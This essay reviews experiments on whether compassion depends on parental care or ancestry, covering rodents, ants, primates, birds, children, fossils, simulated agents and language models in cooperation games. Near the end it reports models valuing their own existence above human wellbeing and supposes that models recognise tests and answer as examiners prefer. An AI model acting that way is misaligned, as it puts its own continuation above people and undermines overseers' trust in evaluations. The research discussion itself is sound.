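| It has a fixed response to some cue | Respond to the cue even when nobody needs help, and ignore a need that comes without the cue |
| It is curious about the companion or the trap | Lose interest as the novelty wears off |

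The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested the first explanation on people in 1981. Students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some were free to leave after two rounds, and others would have to watch all ten. The researchers told half the students that Elaine's attitudes were much like their own, expecting them to feel more for her. Among those who could leave early, 10 of the 11 who thought Elaine was like them offered to take her place, compared with 2 of the 11 who thought she wasn't. A wish to escape an unpleasant sight can't easily explain why those 10 students offered, since they could have left. Critics have suggested that they may have wanted to avoid guilt, or felt that someone so similar was partly themselves.

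Experiments on other animals usually rule out only one or two of the alternatives at a time.

### Ants that free and treat their nestmates

Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues (2009), in *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives*, tied ants down with nylon thread, partly buried them in sand, and left each victim with five ants from a single colony for seven minutes. They ran nine tests in each of six conditions, in which the thread held an active nestmate, a nestmate motionless from cold, an ant from another colony, an ant of another species, a young cricket, or nothing.

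The ants attempted a rescue in all nine tests with an active nestmate and in none of the other 45. They dug, carried sand away, pulled the victim's legs and bit the thread. They threatened or attacked the foreign ants and the cricket.

A chemical distress signal could trigger digging and pulling as fixed responses, but Nowbahari and colleagues find it hard to see how it could direct bites to the thread. The biting is good evidence that the ants can identify an obstacle, but not that they feel concern, because they did nothing for a chilled nestmate that was just as trapped. They may have taken it for dead, but the simpler explanation is that they respond to a signal that only an active ant can send. The same laboratory later compared the colony's castes in *Division of Labor Regulates Precision Rescue Behavior in Sand-Dwelling Cataglyphis cursor Ants* (Nowbahari, Hollis and Durand, 2012)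 and found that foragers gave and received the most help. Foragers work outside the nest, where sand is most likely to trap them.

Some ants also treat injuries. In *Wound-dependent leg amputations to combat infections in an ant society* (2024), Frank, Buffat and colleagues cut the legs of Florida carpenter ants at either the femur (upper leg) or the tibia (lower leg). Nestmates bit off the whole leg of 21 out of 24 ants with infected femur wounds. All 21 survived, and the three that kept their legs died. Nestmates never amputated for tibia wounds, but spent longer licking them.

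The ants' choice of treatment was medically sound. When the researchers amputated legs an hour after infection, they saved ants with femur wounds but not ants with tibia wounds, probably because bacteria spread faster from the tibia. Ants need at least 40 minutes to bite off a leg, which would be too late for a tibia wound. According to Scimex's *Ants treat each other's wounds and can even do amputations*, nestmates' care raised the survival rate for infected tibia wounds from about 15 per cent to 75 per cent.

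However, the ants don't need to understand any of this. They also amputated the legs of 13 out of 17 ants with clean femur wounds, which is not significantly different from the rate for infected wounds. University of Würzburg's *Carpenter Ants* (2025) reports that workers of a related African species also amputate whether or not a wound is infected, and however old it is. Matabele ants, which hunt termites, do distinguish infected wounds and treat them with antimicrobial secretions. *Targeted treatment of injured nestmates* found that infection changes the chemicals on the injured ant's body, which probably prompts nestmates to treat it. Selection could have matched each cue to the treatment that worked, without giving the ants any wish for the injured ant to recover.

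Vasconcelos, Hollis and colleagues (2012) argue in *Pro-sociality without empathy* that a tendency to benefit others is different from a capacity to recognise and share their feelings. They compare a study of ants with a study of rats, in which researchers reported similar rescues but interpreted them differently. If researchers would not infer empathy from a rescue by an ant, they need more evidence than a rescue to infer it in a rat.

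### Fear that spreads between fish

The best evidence in fish concerns contagion, the spread of fear from one animal to another. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2023, zebrafish watched a distressed fish in a separate tank. *The Role of Oxytocin in Early-Life-Stress-Related Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reports that ordinary zebrafish froze at the sight, but mutants without oxytocin or its receptor did not. The fish form of this hormone therefore seems necessary for this contagion.

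Freezing did not help the distressed fish, but it may well protect the fish that freezes, since another's fear is often a sign of a predator. Calm can spread too. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases* reports that zebrafish given the drug citalopram became less anxious and moved away from the bottom of the tank, where frightened zebrafish tend to stay. Untreated fish in the same tank also became less anxious, but copying one another's movements might produce the same result without any shared emotion.

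If oxytocin has the same role in fish and mammals, it may have helped fear spread between animals long before any mammal nursed its young. But it is a poor marker of kindness. *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit* notes that the hormone's signals may not promote social behaviour in zebrafish and can increase fear and stress in mammals.

### The rat and the trapped cagemate

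Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) ran the best-known experiment on rescue in rodents, reported in *Helping a cagemate in need*. They shut one rat in a narrow tube and let its cagemate roam around it. The free rat could open the tube by tipping its door over, though nobody had trained it to. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door reliably, on average by about the seventh day. Only 5 of 40 did so in the control groups, where the tube was empty or held a toy rat. In one of the empty-tube groups, the cagemate was free behind a screen.

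The rats seemed to open the door deliberately. At first they froze when it fell, but later they opened it the same way each time and did not freeze. In another test, nine rats each had two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. They opened both about equally quickly, and the freed rat got an average of 1.5 chips.

The control groups make it unlikely that the rats simply wanted to investigate the tube. But Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude only that the rats acted to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". A rat might also open the door to stop alarm calls. The researchers think this unlikely because only about 15 per cent of their recordings contained alarm calls. But in the first three days, when the rats were still learning, the figure for males was 20 to 27 per cent. The calls could have helped establish a habit of opening the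 door that continued after the calls became rarer.

The rats might also have wanted company. To test this, the researchers used a tube that opened into a separate arena, which kept the two rats apart. Nine rats continued to free their cagemates for about four weeks, and stopped opening the tube when it was empty. But all nine had already spent 12 days in the original set-up, where the freed rat came out to join them.

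In 2014, Alan Silberberg and colleagues published an experiment in which some rats had no history of contact with companions they had freed. Rats that could not join a freed companion were slow to free it, but they did so more readily once release led to contact. The researchers concluded that a desire for contact might explain the behaviour. This is a serious objection, but any such explanation must account for the nine rats in the earlier experiment that kept freeing companions for weeks after contact had stopped. Perhaps watching a companion move about is itself rewarding.

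Later experiments replaced the tube with water, which rodents dislike. In 2020, Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel reported that rats pulled a chain to let another rat out of water even when the two could not meet afterwards. *Helping behavior in prairie voles* (Kitano, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2022) used a door that led from a pool to a safe area. Over successive sessions, voles became faster at opening the door for a soaked companion but not for a dry one. A wish for company should have had the same effect in both cases, unless voles are more interested in a struggling companion than a calm one.

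The test closest to Batson's gave a mixed result. In 2019, Joana Carvalheiro and colleagues repeated the tube experiment but added a dark compartment where the free rat could escape from its trapped cagemate. All but one of the rats that could escape still learned to open the tube. They took longer than rats that couldn't, and the trapped rat's struggling did not seem to affect how soon they opened it. The rats evidently wanted more than to get away, but they may not have been responding to suffering.

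*Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice* describes mutant mice that freed their cagemates and then ignored them or behaved aggressively towards them. The paper recommends testing separately whether an animal can recognise distress, and observing what it does after the rescue.

Experience determines which strangers rats help, whatever their motive. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* found that rats free a stranger only if they have lived with rats of its strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. So rats don't need to be related to those they help, and they have no inborn preference for rats that look or smell like themselves. They seem to learn a category of familiar animals and help any member of it.

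### Voles that comfort their partners

In 2016, James Burkett and colleagues separated pairs of prairie voles, gave one vole in each pair mild electric shocks and then reunited them. The unshocked voles groomed their stressed partners more than they groomed partners that had only been separated from them. According to *A narrative review on oxytocin*, the unshocked voles also matched their partners' fear, anxiety and bodily stress, and the grooming depended on oxytocin. Meadow voles, a related species that doesn't form lasting pairs, did not console their companions.

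Grooming directed at a stressed partner is better evidence of concern than freezing at the sight of one, though grooming might soothe the vole that does it. The comparison between the species is also confounded, because meadow voles are not solitary all year. *Life in groups* reports that the females defend separate territories in summer but nest together in groups of two to ten in winter. In the laboratory, short winter-like days are enough to make meadow voles form attachments to particular companions. Testing them under both long and short days would separate the effects of species from those of season.

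Researchers have since reported consolation in other rodents, including mandarin voles, rats and mice. Consolation may not require a bond between the animals. *Stranger-directed consolation-like behavior in mice in a test of social decision making* (Blumenthal, Kietzman and colleagues, 2025) reports that mice groomed distressed strangers in an experiment about something else.

### Mice and unconscious companions

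In early 2025, three research groups reported that mice appear to give first aid. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*, gave mice an anaesthetised companion. The mice sniffed and groomed it, then bit its mouth and pulled out its tongue. This opened the airway, and the unconscious mouse recovered sooner. They began the more forceful actions only after the companion had been unresponsive for some time, and stopped when it moved again. Sun, Wu and Hong, in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, also found that mice groom an unresponsive companion's face and mouth, which speeds its recovery.

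The behaviour seems to be directed at a specific need. Smithsonian Magazine reports that when researchers put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the other mouse removed it 80 per cent of the time. According to ScienceAlert, mice ignored objects placed in the rectum or genitals. They also mostly left sleeping companions alone.

However, Arakawa (2025) points out in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* that the sleeping mice lay on their bellies, while the unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs, which mice rarely do. An upturned face and an open mouth might be enough to trigger ordinary grooming, during which a mouse may pull the tongue and remove whatever is in the mouth. Arakawa also notes that mice sometimes eat one another. If we wouldn't interpret this as a wish to murder, we may not be justified in interpreting tongue-pulling as a wish to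 rescue.

Swapping the positions would test this explanation. If the mice want to revive their companion, they should also work on an unconscious mouse lying on its belly and ignore a sleeping mouse lying on its back.

The mice might also be acting out of curiosity. *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates* (Lambert, 2025) reports the researchers' argument that curiosity should have faded when they repeated the test over five days, but the behaviour increased slightly. Peggy Mason, who helped run the original rat experiment, replies that mice might take longer than that to lose interest. She compares the mice to someone who accidentally drops $20 in the street, which benefits whoever picks it up but doesn't count as helping them. Burkett sees an altruistic impulse in the mice, but agrees that the results don't show an intention to help.

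Some of the groups' findings also conflict. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that mice dragged the tongues of living, anaesthetised companions but not of dead ones, whereas the first group's mice tended to both. The first group also found that mice did more for familiar companions, while Cao and colleagues found this only in females. These differences are hard to interpret until laboratories use the same postures, drugs and measures.

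Tongue-pulling seems to be innate, since the mice had never met an unconscious animal before. In Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation*, Ben-Ami Bartal thinks this supports the view that animals, including people, have an automatic circuit for helping others. An innate action could still serve a motive, just as a baby's innate sucking serves its hunger. To establish such a motive, the experiments would have to show that a mouse tries something else when tongue-pulling doesn't work.

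A recent experiment comes closer to this by making the help unpleasant to give. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, put pups on the far side of a shallow pool. They tested ten mothers and ten virgin females that had lived with a mother and helped with her pups. Both groups avoided deeper water but crossed it more readily when pups were on the other side. Six of the virgins and five of the mothers still brought pups back through the deepest water, which was 20 millimetres deep. The virgins scored higher overall on the researchers' scale of pup care, although they were clumsier and dropped pups more often.

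The researchers then shut the pups in tubes. Four trained virgin mice opened both tubes and carried pups back, so they were probably not just interested in the tubes. Since the pups were not their own, a motive to care for young can extend beyond an animal's offspring and be strong enough to overcome an aversion. The mice may still have wanted the pups in the nest rather than wanting them to be well.

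### Apes, monkeys and birds that feed others

In an experiment in Louisiana, seven chimpanzees could choose between a tray that fed only themselves and one that also fed a neighbour. The chooser got the same food either way. The chimpanzees chose the second tray 58 per cent of the time when they had a neighbour and 56 per cent of the time when they were alone, and none of the seven chose it significantly more often with a neighbour present. They understood which food they would get, so they seem not to have cared whether the neighbour ate.

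Yet chimpanzees do hand objects to people and other chimpanzees who are reaching for them. One explanation is that chimpanzees compete over food but not over sticks. Another is that they help when someone makes a need obvious. For example, chimpanzees helped more when a partner stretched an arm toward a tool, whereas the neighbours in the tray experiment may have given no clear signal. A more sceptical explanation is that a partner's efforts merely draw a chimpanzee's attention to an object, and the chimpanzee helps by accident when it starts handling it.

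Common marmosets are monkeys with much smaller brains, but they share food more freely. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* describes adults that hold a piece of food, call the young and wait for them to take it. In captive tests, group members may share up to 80 per cent of the food they get. The whole family also carries the infants.

In 2014, Judith Burkart and colleagues tested whether shared infant care explains such differences. They gave 24 groups from 15 primate species, including human children, similar versions of one task. An individual could pull a handle to bring food within the group's reach, but could not reach the food while holding the handle. The amount of infant care from group members other than the mother was a far better predictor than brain size of how often a species provided food. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie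 (Cyanopica cyana)* calls this the most convincing evidence so far that shared care promotes giving.

The main weakness is that, apart from humans, every species in the sample that raised its young cooperatively belonged to one family, the marmosets and tamarins. These species probably inherited shared care from a common ancestor, and may have inherited generosity along with it. If so, they are a single case of the two evolving together, however many of them researchers test. Humans are a second case, but they also differ from other apes in language, diet and much else.

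Birds provide an independent test because cooperative breeding has evolved many times among them. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* estimates that helpers feed the young in about 9 per cent of bird species and perhaps 3 per cent of mammal species. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* compared eight species of the crow family and found that the cooperative breeders were more generous. Males were also more generous in species that nest in colonies. The earlier research surveyed in the paper gave mixed results.

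| Species | Who cares for the young | Result in tests of giving |
|---|---|---|
| Common marmoset | The whole family group | Gives |
| Azure-winged magpie | Parents and helpers | Gives |
| Cotton-top tamarin | The whole family group | Did not give |
| Meerkat | Parents and helpers | Did not give |
| Chimpanzee | Almost only the mother | Did not give |
| Common raven | The two parents | Did not give |

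The tamarins and meerkats show that species with shared care don't always act generously in tests. But animals may fail a test only because they don't understand the apparatus.

Feeding others is also different from responding to their suffering. In 2010, Orlaith Fraser and Thomas Bugnyar reported that ravens often approached and touched companions that had just lost a fight, especially those they had close relationships with. Chimpanzees comfort losers too. Both species seem indifferent if we look only at whether they give others food, but their responses to distress suggest much more compassion. Burkart's comparison may therefore explain why some animals offer food, but not where concern comes from.

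### Helping in young children

Children help before anyone could have taught them much about morality. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 infants aged 18 months. In one task, an adult hanging up washing dropped a clothes peg and reached for it without success. In a control task, the adult threw the peg down on purpose. Twenty-two infants helped in at least one task, usually within seconds and without reward. They rarely picked up objects the adult didn't need. Three young chimpanzees in the same study also handed over objects that were out of reach, but did not help with more complicated problems.

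An adult who drops a peg isn't suffering, so this shows that infants understand goals and like to help with them, not that they are compassionate. A 2009 experiment by Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Tomasello is more informative. Children aged 18 and 25 months watched one adult take or destroy another's belongings, such as a picture she had drawn. The victim showed no emotion, but the children still looked more concerned than when the adult destroyed something unimportant, such as a blank sheet of paper, and they later did more to help the victim.

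The victim's face showed no emotion, so the children must have responded to what had happened to her rather than caught her distress. The rodent experiments described above cannot separate these two explanations, because the victim was always visibly trapped, wet, stressed or unconscious. The children might have imagined losing their own pictures, but that would not explain why they then helped the victim.

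Another experiment tested whether children want to do the helping themselves. In 2012, Robert Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult struggled to reach something. The pupils stayed wide if nobody helped, and narrowed about equally whether the child or another adult helped. The children seemed to want the problem solved more than they wanted credit for solving it. They may have found an unfinished action unsettling, whoever was doing it.

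By this age, children have had two years of care from other people and have often seen people help others. The experiments show that concern appears early and without reward, but they can't establish how much of it children would develop without such care.

### Survival in the fossil record

Several fossils suggest that early humans and their relatives looked after disabled companions. At Dmanisi in Georgia, an individual who lived about 1.8 million years ago had lost all but one tooth years before dying. A Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq lived into middle age with a withered arm, a damaged leg and probably blindness in one eye. In 2024, Mercedes Conde-Valverde and colleagues described a Neanderthal child from Cova Negra in Spain with an abnormal inner ear. The child probably had Down syndrome, severe hearing loss and poor balance, but survived to at least age six.

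Researchers infer from such bones that an individual could not have survived alone, then that others helped, and then that they helped out of compassion. Each step is uncertain. The anthropologist David DeGusta pointed out that wild primates sometimes survive with missing teeth and serious injuries without any special care. The Spanish child is a stronger case, because a young child with these conditions would have needed a lot of attention. Conde-Valverde and colleagues think that a mother who also had to find food could not have provided this alone.

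If fossils of people who lived long after disabling injuries are evidence of care, others in the group helped them for years with little prospect of repayment. Trade alone would not easily explain this, though the helpers may have been relatives. Fossils also cannot show how common such care was, because a disabled person who lived for decades leaves signs of healing on their bones, while one whose companions abandoned them soon after an injury leaves few.

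### Intelligence, company or parental care

The animal evidence counts against the idea that care simply increases with intelligence. Chimpanzees solve most problems better than marmosets do, but are less generous with food. Octopuses are a more extreme case. They can open jars and find their way through mazes, but most species live alone, and researchers have not reported octopuses rescuing or comforting one another. Few researchers have looked, so this is weak evidence that octopuses never do.

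In many octopus species, the mother guards her eggs without eating until they hatch, and then dies. In 1977, Jerome Wodinsky removed two small glands near the eyes of brooding females, and the mothers abandoned their eggs, began to eat again and lived much longer. Hormones therefore seem to control even this sacrifice. Because the mother dies when her eggs hatch, selection could not favour mothers that responded to the changing needs of their hatchlings.

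Intelligence affects how an animal can help. A child can help someone whose face shows no distress, while a mouse may have only one way to treat an unconscious companion. This fits better with reasoning extending concern than with reasoning creating it.

Living in groups isn't enough to produce caring either. Ants live in enormous societies and rescue one another with great precision, but no evidence so far requires us to assume that they care about the victim. *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* reports that rescue occurs in 25 known ant species and has evolved independently more than once, where predators or falling sand often trap ants. Selection can evidently produce elaborate help repeatedly where relatives face the same danger.

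Parental care fits the evidence better, but it has to involve tending young whose needs change, not just guarding eggs. It also seems to matter whether animals other than the mother help. The virgin mice that crossed water for another female's pups show how a motive for care can extend beyond offspring, and the comparisons of primates and crows link shared care to generosity. But the influence may run both ways. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* argues that shared care, cooperation, large brains and helpless infants probably reinforced one another in human evolution, which makes it hard to say which came first. Shared care and generosity might also both evolve more easily in animals that tolerate one another near food and infants.

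Shared ancestry limits all these conclusions. Rats, mice, voles, apes and humans inherited many of the same mechanisms for nursing, attachment and stress from early mammals. Observing consolation in another rodent species therefore adds little independent evidence about what causes it. Birds are a better comparison, because their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago and probably did not feed its young as mammals and most birds do. If ravens do console their companions, concern for others may have evolved at least twice.

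Mammals and birds alone are too few cases to show what causes animals to care for others. Both groups include many species with dependent young, lasting bonds, warm blood and relatively large brains, and any of these might matter. Finding consolation in an animal from a lineage with no history of parental care would tell us more about the cause than finding it in ten more species of rodent.

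## What simulated and trained agents show

Researchers can rerun the evolution of artificial agents with one condition changed, which is impossible with mammals. They decide which agents meet, how the agents learn and what counts as success. They can also inspect the reward that drives an agent, which they can't do with a rat. But they risk building in the concern they are trying to explain.

### Robots that share without a motive

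Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. For each item it delivered, a robot either kept the reward or gave a reward to be split equally among the other seven. A neural network with 33 connection weights steered the robot and determined this choice. The weights were the robot's genes, and robots that scored higher passed on more copies of them.

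The researchers controlled relatedness by cloning. A group of eight clones had a relatedness of 1, a group of eight unrelated robots had 0, and mixed groups fell in between. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 combinations. As Hamilton's rule predicts, sharing became common wherever relatedness was greater than the ratio of cost to benefit and stayed rare wherever it was smaller. Where the two were equal, the level of sharing drifted and differed widely between populations.

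The rule held even though many mutations had large effects and its usual derivation assumes small ones. The robots had no memory and no representation of what another robot needed. This result is consistent with all five views, because none of them rules out helping that evolves without compassion.

Robots can also evolve to avoid helping. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, each robot in a population of 100 worked either with a clone of itself or with a random partner. Over 500 generations, clones evolved to help each other often. Robots with random partners evolved to help less than they would have by accident if they couldn't see their partner. None of the robots could remember past encounters, so they had no way to return a favour.

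### Selecting what agents find rewarding

An early DeepMind experiment came closer to the question of motive by letting selection change what agents found rewarding. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used two games for five players. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when waste fills the water supply, but cleaning earns nothing, so each player does best if someone else cleans. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so players who pick too fast destroy the supply.

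Each agent learned by trial and error. Its reward was the apples it collected plus an inner reward, which a small network calculated from what all five players had recently earned. Selection acted on this network over a longer period, much as evolution might shape what an animal enjoys while the animal learns how to get it.

When each agent had its own inner reward and met others at random, the inner rewards evolved to be selfish. The agents did no better at Cleanup than agents without inner rewards, and only moderately better at Harvest. Wang and colleagues found two arrangements that solved both games. The first grouped cooperative agents together, though this worked only if they also had inner rewards. The second gave all five players the same inner reward and selected it by the group's total score, even though players still met at random.

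In Cleanup, agents only had to find other agents' gains rewarding in themselves to cooperate. Harvest seemed to need a more complicated preference, perhaps to stop others from picking too much. Wang and colleagues think inner rewards helped partly because they turned a distant loss for the group into an immediate one for the learner. This fits the view that social motives make up for limited foresight. But the agents with selfish inner rewards were just as short-sighted, so limited foresight was not enough without selection that favoured cooperation.

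An agent whose inner reward rose when others collected apples was still far from compassionate. It had perfect information about their gains, and nothing in its inner reward concerned suffering as such.

Later researchers have often specified social motives directly. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a common method that rewards each agent partly for its own score and partly for the group's average. Suppose the two parts have equal weight, and an agent in a group of five can give up 1 point so that the other four gain 2 each. Giving up the point raises the group's average by 1.4 and the agent's combined reward by 0.2, so the agent learns to help. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that groups of uniformly altruistic agents earned relatively high rewards, but that some agents seemed to become lazy while others became highly specialised.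 These methods can help produce cooperation, but they can't explain where concern comes from, because the designers supply it.

### Knowing about distress and caring about it

An agent might fail to help because it doesn't know that another is in trouble, or because it knows and doesn't care. Yoshida and Man separated these two possibilities in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and extended the work in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). In their simplest simulation, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, the agent with the food either eats or passes food to its partner. An agent with high energy that doesn't eat has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low. If either agent stays low for ten steps, the run ends.

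The agent learns to reduce its drive, a number that rises when its energy is low. In some versions, the partner's drive also counts at half weight:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

| Can the agent observe its partner's energy? | Does its partner's energy affect its own drive? | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| No | Yes | Passes food often, whether or not the partner needs it |
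| Yes | Yes | Passes food mostly when the partner needs it |

Observation alone made no difference because, without the coupling, an agent gains nothing by passing food. Low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. If an agent with high energy passes food to a partner with low energy, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low itself, which raises its expected drive on the next step by about 0.29. With the coupling, the partner's recovery also lowers the agent's drive by 1.47, so helping is worthwhile.

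The coupling supplied the reason to help, and knowledge made the help more accurate. An agent with the same knowledge but a weight of −0.5 would have a reason to keep its partner hungry, which is how the torturer differs from the nurse.

The result of this first simulation follows almost directly from the reward, because an agent rewarded only for its own energy has no reason to give food away, whatever it can see. A later simulation is a better test because the agents need each other. Both move around a field, and at each step each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other feeds it. Agents without the coupling still didn't learn to help. This counts against the idea that shared vulnerability is enough to produce care. However, accidents were rare and the agents were simple, so more frequent accidents or longer training might have changed the result.

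Yoshida and Man also tested agents that had to work out their partner's state from its appearance. Each agent displayed an "expression" of five numbers that depended on its energy. The agent with the food learned to read its own energy from its own expression, then used the same method on its partner. In one simulation, pairs survived for an average of 342 steps when the agent could read its partner but had no coupling, and 2,812 steps when it also had coupling.

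This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's story of an ape that uses its own brain to model others, except that the agent never winces. It shows that an agent can read another in this way without sharing its distress. However, the program calculated the reward separately from the reading, so no feeling could pass between them, and brains may not keep the two so separate. Pearce could also reply that reading an energy level is not the same as knowing how hunger feels.

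Even the coupled agents might show only emotional contagion, since they help their partners in order to reduce a drive of their own. Researchers could check this by adapting the test Batson ran with his students and giving the agent an easy way to block its partner's signal.

Christov-Moore and colleagues describe another simulation in which help appeared without a reward for helping. An agent tried to keep the widest possible variety of actions and states open, and its designers counted a pet's states as well as its own. The agent gave up some of its own freedom so that the pet could move more freely. The result shows that helping need not come from shared distress, but the agent's help depended on the designers' decision to count the pet.

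### Language models in cooperation games

Language models have much broader abilities than any of these simulated agents, and they developed them without parental care, offspring or evolved kinship. General competence therefore doesn't require the agent itself to have an ancestry like ours. But these models learned from human text and then from human feedback, both of which our ancestry shaped, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether compassion would arise without that ancestry.

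*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether reasoning makes models less cooperative. In its public goods game, each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps or contributes them. The contributions are doubled and split equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200 points, but a player who keeps the points while the other three contribute ends with 250.

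OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when the researchers made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first. They then compared models from four companies against versions that reason before answering, with 100 trials for each game. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

| Model without → with reasoning | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good | Average share given in dictator game |
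|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

These results are weaker evidence than they seem that generosity is a shortcut that calculation replaces, because most of the pairs compare two separate models, which may differ in more than whether they reason. Claude is the cleanest comparison because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in one model, and its cooperation hardly fell. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. In one example of GPT-4o breaking the problem into steps, the steps ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", which may have encouraged it to keep the points.

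The reasoning models were also not especially good at serving their own interests. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by exploiting their contributions, but everyone earned less as the number of o1 players increased. An agent with foresight might have seen the value of sustaining cooperation. Li and Shirado's results therefore show that some kinds of reasoning reduce giving, but not that all foresight does.

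### What newer models changed

By 2026, a model's skill at strategic reasoning was a poor guide to whether it would cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Their scores for coordination and strategic reasoning were fairly similar, but their rates of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-round versions of the game.

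Cooperation fell in some newer models and rose in others. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Google's rate rose from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. This supports the view that how an agent is built matters more than its level of agency, although the comparison can't show which part of a developer's training was responsible.

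The last round is the most informative because a partner can no longer respond to cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as an agent would if it valued cooperation only as a means. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation as an end, but concedes that they may simply not take into account that the round is the last. A fixed habit of being agreeable would produce the same result.

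Cooperation in these games also depends heavily on the partner's conduct. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. The models' average cooperation score was 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with partners who tried to exploit them. A partner's emotion had no significant overall effect, though it had affected models without reasoning. The students in Sznycer and colleagues' experiment also gave less to ungenerous partners, so responding to conduct doesn't rule out compassion. But a model that cared about its partner's feelings should presumably respond to them, unless it thought the emotion was a tactic.

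Cooperation can depend on memory as well as reasoning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. Without explicit reasoning, Llama-4-Scout's contributions to a public good fell from 100 per cent with no history to about 70 per cent with 80 rounds, while Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost every time, however many rounds it saw. In a trust game, Scout's cooperation rose from about 10 per cent with no history to 54 per cent with one round, then fell back to 10 per cent with 80. A longer history can therefore raise or lower cooperation, even in the same model.

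### Consistent preferences

Games measure only one kind of choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options swapped, then checked whether the answers were consistent with one another.

A model is inconsistent if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it answered at random, a quarter of triples of options would form such a cycle, because two of the eight possible sets of answers do. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed one. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems that become more coherent as the models grow. Heylighen, who denies that AI has inherent values, could accept the finding and still call these preferences acquired.

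However, an agent can have consistent preferences without being compassionate. A perfect paperclip maximiser would have no cycles in its preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued their own existence above human wellbeing. They also changed a model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations it had not seen in training. Both findings fit the view that training determines what a capable agent values. But larger models might also be more coherent because they are better at reproducing the rankings implicit in human writing.

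### Why the same answers have several explanations

A model that has read millions of descriptions of kindness can describe what a kind person would do. Laukkonen and colleagues improved GPT-4o's score on a safety benchmark without further training by prompting it to reflect on principles that included boundless care. This shows how easily researchers can draw caring conduct out of a model. Imitation doesn't prove that a model lacks concern, since children also learn partly by copying. But a model that cared and one that only imitated care could give identical answers.

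Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback may also explain why models give so readily when they answer at once, because people tend to reward answers that sound considerate. Affonso cites experiments in which training on human feedback strengthened models' bias toward inaction in moral choices to 45 percentage points, compared with 5 in people. Testing the same model before and after such training would help to show which behaviour it learned from text and which from feedback.

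Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Li and Shirado began their instructions by telling the model that it was taking part in a study. Affonso replaced the names of the choices with arbitrary letters, but a model could still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from its well-known payoffs. It might then give the textbook answer, or the answer it predicts an examiner would prefer.

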